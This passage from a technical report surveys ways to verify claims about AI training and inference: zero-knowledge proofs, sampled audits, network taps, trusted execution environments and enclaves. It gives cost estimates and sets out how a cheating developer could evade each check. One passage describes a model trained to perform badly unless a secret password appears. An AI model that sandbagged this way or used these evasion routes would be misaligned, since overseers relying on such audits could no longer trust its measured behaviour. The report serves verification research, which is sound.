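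Two later systems, zkDL and Kaizen (2024), were built for deep networks. zkDL reduced the computation needed by exploiting the regular structure of neural networks. Kaizen proved complete steps of gradient descent, including the backward pass, on VGG-11, an image classifier with 10.1 million weights. According to Liang and colleagues, each step took 882 seconds to prove, the proof was 1.63 MB, and the Verifier checked it in 130 milliseconds. At that speed, proving 1.2 million steps one after another would take more than 33 years, and Llama 3.1 405B has about 40,000 times as many weights as VGG-11.

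Work on proofs of training for language models has concentrated on fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model for a particular use. LoRA, a popular method, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small adapter alongside them. The adapter for a weight matrix is two thin matrices whose product has the same shape as the original. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536 weights, compared with 16.8 million in the original. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls this approach the natural starting point for proofs of training because the base model stays fixed. The Prover can commit to the base model once and then only to the adapter after each update.

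*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports that proving one training step at 2,048 tokens takes 16.8 seconds for an adapter of rank 8 and 31.2 seconds for rank 16. The proof covers the AdamW update and the choice of each batch from a committed data set. The method combines the proofs of single steps into one per epoch and then one for the whole run, which is 4 to 6 MB and takes less than 200 milliseconds to check. The Prover can also show that it kept to quotas on data from each source, but not that the sources were labelled correctly. Replacing the usual arithmetic with approximations that suit the proof raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 2 to 3 per cent.

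Even at 31.2 seconds each, 1,000 such steps would take less than nine hours to prove, which a company might accept for a model it wanted to certify.

These results don't carry over to pre-training, in which every weight changes at every step. They would also do little to help enforce a rule on total compute, since fine-tuning uses little of that compute. They are probably most useful for showing that a developer applied a required safety procedure to a model it had already committed to.

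### A proof about the finished model

zkLLMPoT, which Liang and colleagues published in October 2026, looks much faster. The name stands for a zero-knowledge proof of training for large language models, but the system does not prove the training steps. It proves that a finished set of weights reaches a stated score.

The Verifier chooses what to measure, such as the loss on a kind of text, and the range of acceptable scores. The Prover then commits to the weights. The Verifier reveals the test texts only after this commitment, so the Prover can't adjust the model to suit them. The Prover runs the model on the texts and proves that the committed weights produce the claimed score. Since the proof covers a single forward evaluation, it takes the same amount of computation whether training took a thousand steps or a million.

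The proof does not show how the Prover obtained the weights. The Prover could have exceeded a compute cap, trained on forbidden data or stolen the model, and the proof would still be valid. Liang and colleagues warn against reading the certificate as a guarantee of a model's provenance or safety. The system does suit rules about results, such as Shavit's example of a rule that a coding model must not exceed a set score on a specified test. But a Prover could evade such a rule by training the model to do badly unless the prompt contains a secret password.

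The timings are also less reliable than they appear because Liang and colleagues did not time a complete proof. They measured the main operations separately, on made-up numbers of the right dimensions, and added up the results.

The table compares zkLLMPoT with the earlier systems. It also includes ZKAudit, which proved training steps on a small image model, and Confidential-DPproof, which proves that a trainer added the noise that a privacy method requires. All figures except those for Verifiable Fine-Tuning come from Liang and colleagues.

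| System | Model | What it proves | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues (2023) | Logistic regression, about 1,000 weights | The training | 600 s, plus 3,690 s for commitments | 350 MB | 30 s |
| ZKAudit (2024) | MobileNet v2, 3.5 million weights | One training step | 328 s | 9 kB | 6 ms |
| Kaizen (2024) | VGG-11, 10.1 million weights | One training step | 882 s, plus 218 s for commitments | 1.63 MB | 130 ms |
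| Confidential-DPproof (2024) | Logistic regression, 41,000 weights | Private training | 100 hours | None: the Verifier takes part throughout | 100 hours |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning (2025) | Language model with an adapter of rank 8 | Adapter updates | 16.8 s per step | 4–6 MB for the run | Under 200 ms for the run |
| zkLLMPoT (2026) | Language models, 1.1–1.5 billion weights | The finished model's score | 41–59 s, plus 138–206 s for commitments | 17–20 MB | Under 500 ms |

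### How fast are costs falling?

Zero-knowledge proofs have advanced fastest for inference, the ordinary use of a finished model. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* still described zero-knowledge methods as thousands of times slower than inference without a proof. At the meeting summarised in *AViD Workshop 2026*, Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois described how his group and others had narrowed the gap over two years.

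In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype it built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. The prototype proves that a particular model produced a particular reply. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. For instance, a regulator might use them to confirm that a data centre was serving customers.

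The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights that uses about 17 billion of them for each token. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) explains that the provider first commits to the weights, then proves replies in batches after the model has produced them. Every token is known by then, so the Prover can process a whole reply at once instead of token by token. The amount of computation depends on the 17 billion active weights rather than the full 400 billion. The weights pass through the GPU one layer at a time, so a single H100 with 80 GB of memory can produce the proofs.

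That one chip proves about 110 tokens a second. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that this takes about 72 times the GPU time of ordinary serving, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested. By comparison, Liang and colleagues' estimate of 131 seconds for 512 tokens on a 13-billion-weight model comes to about 4 tokens a second. FlashProve is faster partly because it uses a newer chip and partly because it batches replies. With one reply at a time, it proves only 17 tokens a second.

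The Verifier's workload has not fallen in the same way. A FlashProve proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is 18.78 MB and takes 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads. Pogorelec's figures imply that an H100 serving the model normally processes 1,024 tokens in about 0.13 seconds, so a Verifier with the weights and the right hardware could redo the computation faster than it could check the proof. The proof's advantage is that checking it requires neither the weights nor that hardware. FlashProve relies on hash functions, which should withstand quantum computers, whereas the soundness of zkLLMPoT depends on a mathematical problem that a large quantum computer could solve.

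### What a backward pass would add

FlashProve covers only the forward pass. Suppose that a layer multiplies its input X by its weights W to give Y. In the backward pass, the chips receive the gradient for Y, written dY, and compute two more products:

- dX = dY·Wᵀ, which goes back to the previous layer
- dW = Xᵀ·dY, which shows how to change the weights

(The raised T means that rows and columns are swapped.) The Prover must therefore prove three matrix products for each layer instead of one. It must also prove the derivatives of the non-linear functions and show that the backward pass uses the same X as the forward pass.

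In the update step, AdamW takes a square root and divides for every weight, and both operations take a lot of computation to prove in a finite field. The Prover must also commit to the weights, which takes FlashProve about 39 minutes. That hardly matters for a finished model, because one commitment covers some 16 million requests, but during training the weights change at every step, so the Prover must keep committing to new ones.

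In training, large batches would keep the commitment time small relative to the proving time. One step of Llama's run processed about 16 million tokens, which FlashProve would take around 42 hours to prove on one H100, even if Llama used as few weights per token as Maverick. A 39-minute commitment would add less than 2 per cent to that. Committing to AdamW's two running averages as well would bring the total to around 5 per cent, though training needs more precise numbers than the 4-bit weights in the test, which would add more time.

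Sequence length is a greater difficulty. FlashProve accepts at most 1,024 tokens per request, while Llama was trained mostly on sequences of 8,192 tokens. A sequence eight times as long has 64 times as many attention scores, or eight times as many per token. Softmax, which is applied to these scores, is already among the parts of a proof that take the most computation.

### Does the estimate of 500,000 still stand?

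In 2025 Baker and colleagues estimated that proving a training run would take roughly 500,000 times as much computation as the training itself. This is consistent with the older systems. If a GPU takes about two milliseconds to run an ordinary training step on a network as small as Kaizen's, then 882 seconds of proving is about 440,000 times as long.

The 2025 estimate is now a poor guide to how much overhead the method needs. If each operation in the backward pass took as much work to prove as one in the forward pass, including the backward pass would roughly triple both the training computation and the proving work, so the ratio would stay at FlashProve's 70 to 95. Meta's training speed implies a similar ratio. Its chips averaged around 400 trillion operations a second each, just over 100 times the roughly 3.7 trillion that FlashProve proves at 110 tokens a second. Longer sequences, more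 precise numbers and the AdamW update could push the ratio to several hundred or perhaps a few thousand, which would still be at least a hundred times lower than the 2025 estimate.

However, this is an extrapolation from inference. Nobody has tested it by proving full training steps on a large language model, so there is still no measured figure to replace 5×10⁵.

Even the optimistic figure, 100 times the compute used for training, is far too high for a frontier developer. Proving every step of Llama's run would require 1.6 million H100s for as long as the training lasted. The remaining way to reduce the compute is to prove only a random sample of the steps.

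## Can zero-knowledge proofs of random samples be enough?

If a Prover commits to its intermediate results during training, it can wait until the Verifier picks steps at random and then generate the compute-intensive proofs for only those steps. The chance of detection is the same as when replaying random segments, but the Verifier never sees the weights or the data. Two earlier systems, zkMLaaS and VeriML, worked this way and proved only randomly chosen parts of the training, according to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025).

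How much computation sampling saves depends on the overhead of each proof. As with replay, checking 459 randomly chosen steps gives a 99 per cent chance of catching a Prover that falsified 1 per cent of them. If proving a step takes 100 times as much computation as training it, 459 proofs add 3.8 per cent to the computation for a Llama-sized run. At 10,000 times, the proofs take nearly four times as much computation as the whole run. At 500,000 times, the 2025 estimate by Baker and colleagues, they take 191 times as much.

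*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* reports measurements of VeriLoRA, a system that proves fine-tuning steps for LoRA adapters. On a model with 7 billion weights, proving a step took 5,000 times as long as running it with a 64-token input, and 11,100 times as long with a 2,048-token input. At ratios like these, even a few hundred complete steps are too many to prove, so the Verifier has to sample within steps as well.

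### The design, step by step

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed a scheme of this kind for pre-training dense models. They argue against Shavit's 2023 view that zero-knowledge proofs cannot efficiently handle "long sequences of gradient updates on billion-parameter models".

Before training, the Prover writes a specification of one complete training step. It lists the operations in each layer with their dimensions, the number formats, the order in which the chips add numbers, the communication between machines and the random seeds. The Prover includes only a hash of this file in its opening commitment. The Verifier can work out the number of layers and the model's rough size, but not the rest of the architecture. In Liang and colleagues' system, the architecture is public.

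During training, the chips compute Merkle roots of six tensors (arrays of numbers) in every layer at every step: the layer's input and output, the output of attention, and the queries, keys and values used to compute attention. The roots go into a hash chain, in which each hash depends on the one before. The Verifier commits to a secret random seed before the run and reveals it only after signing the end of the chain. The seed determines which steps and entries the Prover must prove, so neither side can adjust the selection.

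All these hashes come from the Prover, which could invent a consistent set for a computation that its cluster never performed. The Verifier therefore installs network taps on the links between servers. The taps hash the intermediate results and gradients that the servers exchange, and the Prover's tensors must match those hashes. In a weaker version, a programmable network card in the Prover's own machines does the hashing and attests to its firmware. Neither version covers traffic between chips inside one server, where large runs usually split the work of each layer.

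The taps use SHA-256, a standard hash that ordinary hardware can compute fast enough to keep up with network traffic. The Prover hashes its tensors with Poseidon, which is slow on such hardware but needs about a hundredth as many constraints as SHA-256 to check inside a proof.

When the Verifier challenges a step, the Prover loads the saved weights and runs the step again on its own chips. It passes the results as "hints" to a public checker program, which must compare them with the committed roots before using them. The checker runs inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which proves that a program ran correctly on hidden inputs. A missing constraint in this machinery could let the Prover prove a false statement, so both sides would need to examine it closely.

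In the example from the explanation of matrix products, the Prover lets the checker verify the top-left entry of C by hinting the first row of A (1, 2), the first column of B (5, 7) and the entry itself, 19. The checker uses Merkle paths to confirm that these numbers belong to the committed matrices, then calculates 1×5 + 2×7 = 19. In a real layer, the row and column each hold thousands of numbers, and the checker must round after each addition exactly as the chip did.

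The random-vector test would be much quicker, but it fails for floating-point numbers because rounding makes its two sides differ slightly even when the product is right. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore check individual entries. To limit the work, they check only a few thousand randomly chosen entries in each tensor.

### Three kinds of proof

A genesis proof ties the published commitment to real hardware. The Verifier picks random examples from the committed data set. The Prover runs one full training step on them from the starting weights, then proves that the step followed the specification. Because the Verifier picks the examples after the commitment, the Prover can't prepare the step in advance.

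In-training step proofs cover the run itself. The Verifier names a step, a tensor and some random entries in that tensor, and the Prover proves that those entries follow from the committed inputs. This challenge may involve a single operation, one layer or a complete step. Larger challenges also check that each layer starts from the output of the previous one, and that the new weights follow from the old weights and the gradients.

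An ex-ante attestation is a promise made before training, such as a ceiling on total operations. The Prover includes the ceiling in its first commitment, and every step proof carries a running total. The checker adds the operations that the secret specification requires for that step and confirms that the total is still under the ceiling. The chips could still exceed the ceiling, but a Prover that declared the extra steps could no longer produce a valid proof. The Prover could also promise that the run includes no reinforcement learning, or that a public classifier flags less than a given share of the data.

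The running total comes from the specification, not from a measurement of the chips, so a Prover might try to declare too little. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider four ways of doing this:

- If the layers are wider than declared, the Merkle tree of the weights has the wrong shape, and opening a weight in the genesis proof exposes the difference.
- If the model has extra layers, the committed chain of layers stops too early, and the gradients don't fit the declared model.
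- If the Prover uses extra data, some steps contain examples from outside the committed set. Seven random checks have a 99 per cent chance of exposing a data set twice the declared size, and 49 checks expose one that is 10 per cent larger.
- If the Prover runs extra steps, the taps count more rounds of communication than it declared.

A compute ceiling is therefore much easier to check than a claim about what the data contains. But the step count depends on taps covering every link between the servers, and none of these checks would reveal a separate run on machines without taps.

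### What the samples miss

The default is to check 4,605 random entries in a tensor. If 1 per cent of the entries are wrong, the chance that every sample misses them is 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 8×10⁻²¹. The published figure of 10⁻²⁰ is therefore correct and slightly cautious. Smaller deviations are much more likely to escape:

| Share of the tensor's entries that are wrong | Chance that 4,605 samples miss them all |
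|---|---|
| 1% | 8×10⁻²¹ |
| 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.01% | 63% |
| One entry in 33.6 million (2,048 tokens × 16,384 values) | 99.99% |

One of the large weight matrices in Llama 3.1 405B has 872 million entries, so changing 0.01 per cent of them would alter about 87,000 weights. Later layers might not expose such a change, because the Prover can calculate them correctly from the false values. Checking ten times as many entries would reduce the chance of missing a 0.1 per cent deviation to 10⁻²⁰, but take ten times as much work. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues concede that they have no theorem for deviations below 1 per cent.

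Entries in attention outputs take more work to recompute, so the compute estimate allows for only 500 samples from each of those tensors. Even if 1 per cent of a tensor's entries are wrong, 500 samples have a 0.7 per cent chance of missing them all.

These odds apply only to a tensor that the Verifier challenges. Over a whole run, a false step is more likely to escape because the Verifier never selects it. If the Verifier challenges 1,000 random steps and 1 per cent of all steps are false, the chance that it misses every false one is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 4.3×10⁻⁵. But if only one step in 1.2 million is false, the Verifier has just a 1 in 1,200 chance of selecting it, which is the same gap that replay leaves.

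Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest an audit with only ten proofs of complete steps. If 1 per cent of steps were false, those ten would include a false one about 10 per cent of the time. Most of the other challenges (10,000) each check a single operation. The audit would probably catch a change that affected whole steps, but could easily miss one confined to a single operation in one layer.

### Measurements and estimates

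Nobody has built this system, but its designers measured the slowdown from making chips give identical results every time, using a Llama model with 7 billion weights on eight H100s. They also tested a way of hashing tensors during training, which added 1.6 to 3.3 per cent overhead. In their budget, they assume that better code will reduce this to 0.5 to 1.5 per cent. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* describes a related system that commits to tensors during fine-tuning and later re-executes sampled blocks in trusted hardware. Its measured overhead was 11 to 36 per cent.

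The figures for the proofs themselves are estimates. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume 90 constraints for each multiplication and addition, though the true number could be from 50 to 150. They also assume that a GPU can prove a million constraints a second, which they admit may be optimistic.

Batch size matters more. The estimate for proving a full step assumes 2,048 tokens, while a full-sized step of Llama's run processed about 16 million. Each weight's gradient is a sum over all tokens in the batch, so checking the same number of gradient entries for the real batch would raise the total work more than 200-fold. The Verifier could instead check a small random part of the batch, but then the Prover could hide false work in the rest.

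The estimate also allows six Merkle openings per sampled entry, although a typical entry depends on more than 32,000 input numbers. Six would be enough only if one opening could cover a whole row or column. The Prover would also have to commit to each weight matrix both by row and by column, because the forward pass uses one and the backward pass uses the other.

Storage is another difficulty. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest keeping the weights from the latest 100 steps, which would take 81 TB for a model of Llama's size. At Meta's training speed, that covers about ten minutes, but the Verifier reveals its choices only after the run ends. Keeping the weights from all 1.2 million steps would take nearly a million terabytes, and a proof of the weight update needs the optimiser state too. The Prover would therefore have to regenerate old steps from checkpoints, much as in replay. Alternatively,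 the Verifier could reveal a new seed at the end of each short window of training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues outline this variant, but say their security bounds do not carry over to it.

### Thirteen open problems

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, or until mid-2029. They compare this with six to ten years for custom verification chips. Their list of thirteen open problems includes a version of attention's backward pass that always gives the same result without slowing training much. The design also needs a fixed rule for matching network traffic to tensors, since the traffic's format depends on software settings.

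Hardware faults could make honest Provers fail. At published fault rates, a run of Llama's size would contain about 100 to 1,000 silent errors, and nobody has a reliable way to tell them from deliberate changes. Other problems include traffic inside servers and training spread over several data centres.

The design also leaves out mixture-of-experts and reinforcement learning, two techniques that many current models rely on. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few parts of the network, so the Prover would also have to commit to the route each token took. For reinforcement learning, the Prover would have to commit to the random seeds used to generate the model's attempts and prove that the committed model produced those attempts. The designers suggest starting with mathematics and programming tasks, because a fixed program can score the answers.

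One of the three designers has since sought funding to develop and formally analyse such protocols, starting with limits on pre-training compute. In his application, Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* (2026), he expects that if the project fails, it will most likely be because no protocol is both affordable and robust to attack.

### Has anyone proved backpropagation?

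The designers consider proving backpropagation the riskiest of the open problems. They write that nobody has demonstrated such a proof for a model with at least a million parameters.

Taken literally, this is wrong. Kaizen (presented in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, 2024) and ZKAudit both proved training steps on networks above that size. The designers themselves, in their survey of earlier work, credit *zkDL* (2023) with training proofs for networks with tens of millions of parameters. VeriLoRA proves the backward pass through models with up to 13 billion parameters, although training changes only the small adapter.

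However, all of these systems use fixed-point arithmetic. In their detailed list of problems, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues make the narrower claim, which these systems do not contradict, that nobody has proved backpropagation for a full language model in the floating-point arithmetic that GPUs use. Their target is a transformer (the standard design for language models) with at least a million weights, whose proved gradients match the GPU's bit for bit.

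The fixed-point results are still encouraging because they show that the backward pass is not an obstacle. But the fixed-point systems rely on fast tests of whole matrices, which rounding breaks, so they are a poor guide to how much computation a floating-point proof would need. A developer could avoid the problem by training entirely in whole-number arithmetic, but the designers know of no frontier model pre-trained that way.

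### The same argument for inference

Sampling can tolerate a much higher overhead for inference than for training, because a large data centre produces far more tokens than a training run has steps. Suppose an agreement allows a data centre to run approved models but not to train new ones. Taps record the traffic in and out, and the Prover must be able to show that any given token came from an approved model.

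If proving a token takes a million times as much computation as producing it, a data centre that sets aside 0.1 per cent of its computing power can prove one token in a billion. The Verifier picks those tokens at random, so a Prover could send about a billion false tokens, on average, before the Verifier picked one. At a few bytes each, the false tokens would carry a few gigabytes of hidden data. A single set of gradients for a model with a trillion weights would take about a terabyte at one byte per weight, so sending false tokens would be a poor way to train a model secretly.

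This calculation leaves out the context. A language model computes each token using stored keys and values for all the earlier tokens. If the proof has to start from the original prompt, it must cover all those tokens too. With 10,000 tokens of context, the overhead rises from a million to about ten billion.

The Prover can avoid this by committing to the stored keys and values and proving only the step that produced the chosen token. This reduces the computation needed for the proof by a factor of 10,000, but it increases the amount of data that a cheating Prover could smuggle out by the same factor, because a false step can then pass on false keys and values as well as a false token. If the keys and values take up 30 kilobytes per step, a billion false steps could carry 30 terabytes.

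Proving a whole reply at once is better, because the proof covers each token only once. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* lists two systems, DeepProve and zkAgent, that do this for small models. Anthropic's FlashProve does it for a far larger model. Its overhead is roughly 100, so 0.1 per cent of the computing power would be enough to prove one reply in 100,000. A Prover could then expect to send about 100,000 false replies before the Verifier picked one. At FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens per request, those replies would contain at most about 100 million tokens.

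A Verifier willing to accept weaker evidence could check far more replies. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) cuts proving time from minutes to milliseconds. The Prover commits to all the intermediate values in a computation, then opens a few along random paths from the output back to the input. The method depends on different models producing clearly different intermediate values, which held for an image classifier and for Llama-2-7B. It exposed the forgeries the researchers tried, but a better one might still go undetected.

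Even a perfect proof shows only that the Prover ran a particular program. If the Prover could choose the program, it could give a valid proof of a training step and send out the result as though it were a reply. An inference-only rule therefore also needs a list of approved code and weights, or a test that distinguishes inference from training without revealing the code or weights.

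## What does trusted execution attest, and how large a run can it cover?

Zero-knowledge proofs take so much computation because they assume nothing about the machine that did the training. A trusted execution environment (TEE) avoids most of that work by relying on the chip to shield the training program and attest to what it loaded. Chip makers sell this feature as confidential computing and developed it for cloud customers who want to hide their data from the cloud company, so it needs additions before it can support a claim about training.

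### From power-on to a signed report

When a machine starts under secure boot, a chip checks that its firmware carries the manufacturer's signature and runs only firmware that passes. Nvidia's GPUs then block any change to the firmware until the next reset (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*).

Measured boot keeps a record of what the machine loads. Each piece of software hashes the next one before handing over control, and the hardware folds that hash into a register:

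new value = H(old value, H(next program))

Software can add to the register but cannot set it to a chosen value, so a program cannot hide what loaded before it.

The processor then sets up a confidential virtual machine, which runs a complete operating system in a protected part of memory. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. The processor encrypts this memory with keys that the owner's operating system never receives, and is designed to detect tampering with the contents.

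To prove this to an outsider, the hardware needs its own key. Nvidia fuses a private signing key into each GPU at the factory, and according to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, no software or firmware can access it. The Verifier sends a random number, and the chip signs a report containing its measurements and that number, so the Prover can't reuse an old report. Certificates link the chip's key to the manufacturer's root key, so the Verifier has to trust the manufacturer, which a rival government may be unwilling to do.

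A training job needs both a processor and GPUs, and the GPUs sit outside the processor's protected memory. According to Nvidia, the GPU performs its own measured boot, opens an encrypted session with its driver inside the confidential virtual machine, and then produces its signed report. On current servers, the processor and GPU exchange data through a bounce buffer, which is ordinary memory that both can access. The owner can read the buffer, but the data in it are encrypted. A newer standard, TDISP, lets the processor admit the GPU to the protected environment directly, but both chips have to support it.

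The Verifier compares the reports from the processor and the GPU with published reference values. A cloud customer would then send its secrets, such as the key that decrypts its model.

### What a report proves

A valid pair of reports proves that, when the processor and GPU answered the Verifier's request, both were genuine, had known firmware, were in confidential mode and had loaded software with a particular hash. If the hardware's protections hold, the owner cannot tamper with that software afterwards.

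The reports do not show what data the program read, how many steps it ran, or whether another machine was training something else. The hash is also useless unless the Verifier knows what code it stands for, so someone the Verifier trusts has to read the source code and recompile it to confirm that the hash matches.

To prove a training claim, the program must therefore keep its own records. It can hash each batch as it reads it, count the steps, and work out the number of operations from the size of the model and the number of tokens. For Llama 3.1 405B, each full-sized step would add about 4×10¹⁹ operations to the total. Calculating the operations is easier than measuring them, because Nvidia's profiling tools switch themselves off in confidential mode to avoid leaking secrets. At the end of the job, the program asks the hardware to include one more value in a signed report:

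H(starting weights, batch hashes, number of steps, total operations, final weights)

The attestation report now ties a known program to a particular log. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists claims that such evidence might support, including that total compute stayed below a threshold, that training did not use a prohibited data set, and that a safety test gave a certain result. It rates this use of TEEs as still needing research and development.

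A large run is made up of many jobs, since every restart after an interruption would need a new report. As with the segments in replay, the Verifier has to check that each job starts from the weights the previous one ended with.

Even an unbroken chain can omit abandoned branches. A Prover could train the same stretch five times with different settings and show only the best result, hiding four-fifths of the computation. To prevent this, the hardware needs a counter that its owner cannot turn back. Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026) propose a similar safeguard in *Towards TEE-Certified DP*. Where the hardware has storage that the owner cannot roll back, their system records any failed check there, so the same environment cannot certify later work.

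### How much does it slow the work down?

A GPU does arithmetic at almost full speed in confidential mode. The slowdown comes from encrypting commands and data as they move between chips, so it depends on how much a workload communicates.

Most of the measurements concern inference. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) ran Llama 2 models entirely inside Intel's trusted execution environments and lost less than 10 per cent of throughput on a single processor. With two processors, the loss under TDX, one of those environments, rose to between 12 and 24 per cent, partly because the hardware encrypts all traffic between them. On an Nvidia H100 GPU, the loss was 4 to 8 per cent.

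*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) gives the most detailed overhead figures for newer chips. Asad and Grunseid both work at Confidential.ai, so they may have a commercial interest in reporting low overhead, but their method was careful. They ran each workload on the same server, with eight B200 GPUs, first with confidential mode on and then with it off. Well-configured inference lost 1 to 3 per cent of throughput in confidential mode.

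Standard software lost 30 to 40 per cent of its performance in confidential mode, but better software can remove the causes. Each command to the GPU took 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode, compared with 3.5 normally. A test program that sent 181 commands per step took 2.4 times as long, but when Asad and Grunseid bundled the commands into one, the slowdown fell to 4 per cent. Some software also left the GPU idle while waiting for encrypted copies to finish. Nvidia reported losses of 1 to 7.5 per cent in its own tests on the later B300.

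Training loses more than well-configured inference because the GPUs exchange more data. Asad and Grunseid timed three training set-ups on all eight GPUs:

| Model | Time per step, normal mode | Time per step, confidential mode | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 41 billion weights, 16-bit numbers | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| Dense, 41 billion weights, 8-bit numbers | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| Mixture-of-experts, about 43 billion weights | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

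They attribute the whole slowdown to encrypted traffic between the GPUs. Their summary gives a range of 10 to 13 per cent for training, which leaves out the 24 per cent slowdown they measured with 8-bit arithmetic. They argue that 8-bit arithmetic shortens each training step, so communication takes up more of it, but in their own timings the 8-bit step was slightly longer even without encryption. The 8-bit test is worth repeating because some developers now train large models in 8-bit numbers.

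### One server, one rack and thousands of chips

With Nvidia's Protected PCIe mode, a TEE can cover all eight GPUs in an H100 server. Nvidia's Blackwell servers also encrypt the links between GPUs, and the training tests above used those encrypted links. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* described confidential computing as unavailable for jobs that use more than one GPU. That claim came from an earlier paper by Petrie and colleagues and was out of date, because Nvidia had already released Protected PCIe.

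In May, *AViD Workshop 2026* described current systems as typically unsuitable for large-scale training and for running models whose weights take up several terabytes. Asad, who gave a talk there on the problem, has benchmarks that are consistent with that judgement, since they cover no more than one server. Eight B200s have about 1.5 TB of usable memory. The finished Llama model would fit in that, but training it would not, because the weights and optimiser state take up about 4 TB before counting the gradients.

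Traffic between servers is the main obstacle. In an ordinary cluster, a network card can read directly from a GPU's memory. Confidential mode blocks this, so the data have to go from the GPU to its processor, across the network to another processor, and from there to the second GPU. The encrypted channel between each GPU and its processor carries only about 10 GB a second, because a single processor core does all the encryption. (Another of Asad and Grunseid's tests recorded 3.5 GB a second.)

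In Meta's Llama run, each chip held about 3.2 billion weights. Assuming four bytes for each gradient and two for each updated weight, a chip would have to send about 19 GB per step, and receive as much, to combine its gradients with those of the other copies of the model. At 10 GB a second, this would take about two seconds if both directions run at once, or four if one core has to handle both. A full-sized step took about six seconds at the speed Meta reported, so by this rough estimate the transfers could make each step up to 60 per cent longer, though less if the chips can compute while they wait. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers, so their results can't be used to check this estimate.

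TDISP could restore the fast route by bringing the network card into the protected environment too, but the tested servers did not support it.

Newer hardware extends the protected area from a server to a rack. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 has 72 GPUs, and Nvidia states that its confidential computing covers the whole rack. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that the platform is in production, and several cloud companies are adopting the confidential mode. In *Confidential AI Solutions*, Nvidia promises nearly the same speed as without encryption. Even if each GPU had no more memory than a B200, the rack would hold 13 TB, about three times Llama's training state. But a run on 16,384 GPUs would need 228 racks, and the traffic between them would still need protection.

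A Verifier that receives 72 valid reports also has to know that they come from the same rack and the same job. Otherwise the Prover could substitute one machine's report for another's. In a conference talk, two Nvidia engineers, Nertney and Gilson (2026), presented a way to extend confidential computing over several machines, but listed open problems in attesting dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as one system.

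On present evidence, a TEE can cover a training job on eight GPUs with a modest slowdown. In principle, it could also cover a job on thousands, with each server checking the others' reports and accepting gradients only from attested machines over encrypted connections. No one yet knows how fast such a cluster would run or how reliable thousands of linked reports would be over several months.

### Ordinary GPUs with an enclave to check them

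Two groups have avoided this problem by training on ordinary GPUs and using a small TEE, or enclave, to recompute random samples. This is a form of replay in which the enclave replaces Shavit's trusted cluster and, like the cluster, reports only whether the check passed.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTune, a system for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a secret model. The enclave used in the tests had only 16 GB of memory, too little for a whole training step of a language model, so AFTune divides the run into blocks, each covering a few layers for a few steps. During training, the GPUs hash everything that crosses a block's boundary, including the values passed from layer to layer, the gradients coming back, and the weights and optimiser state at the block's start and end. To check a block, the enclave loads the recorded inputs,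 repeats the computation, and compares its results with the recorded outputs.

All the hashes come from the cloud company, but neighbouring blocks share edges. A false value recorded at an edge will conflict with the block that should have produced it. The company can make that block agree only by falsifying its inputs too, which moves the conflict further back. Eventually the false values must conflict with the starting weights or the training data, which the company can no longer change.

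Hashing and storing the values slowed training by 11 per cent for a model with 14 billion weights and large blocks, and by 36 per cent for one with 8 billion weights and small blocks. These tests used a simple update rule. Switching to AdamW, which has more state to save and hash, raised the smaller model's overhead from 21 to 33 per cent at a medium block size. The enclave took about two minutes to check four layers of the larger model over 16 steps.

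The chance of catching a cheat depends on which blocks the enclave checks. In one example, the cheat replaced a tenth of the training examples in a 128-block run but packed them together so that they affected only two blocks. Checking a fifth of all blocks at random would catch this 36 per cent of the time. Checking half as many, all from the 16 blocks that read the training data, would catch it 98 per cent of the time. The check works because the customer supplied the data and knows its hash. Under a treaty, the data would come from the Prover, so the enclave could compare it only with the Prover's earlier commitment.

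The design would need changes for a frontier run because of how much data it stores. For the 8-billion-weight model, AFTune stored at least 131 GB for 128 steps. In a full-sized step of Llama 3.1 405B, the values and gradients at a single edge between layers would take up about 1.1 TB. Storing them at an edge every four layers would take 36 TB per step. The Prover could keep only the hashes and regenerate the values when the Verifier asks for a block, but only if the GPUs can reproduce them bit for bit.

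In the system built by Ge and colleagues, the enclave takes part in the training. They aim to prove that a trainer used differential privacy, a method that adds random noise to each update so that the model reveals little about any one person in the data. The enclave holds the weights, the optimiser state and the source of the noise. At each step, the enclave waits until the GPU has sent its gradients, then decides at random whether to recompute them. It adds the noise and applies the update itself, while any recomputation continues in the background. Because the final model comes out of the enclave, the certificate also establishes that these weights came from this run.

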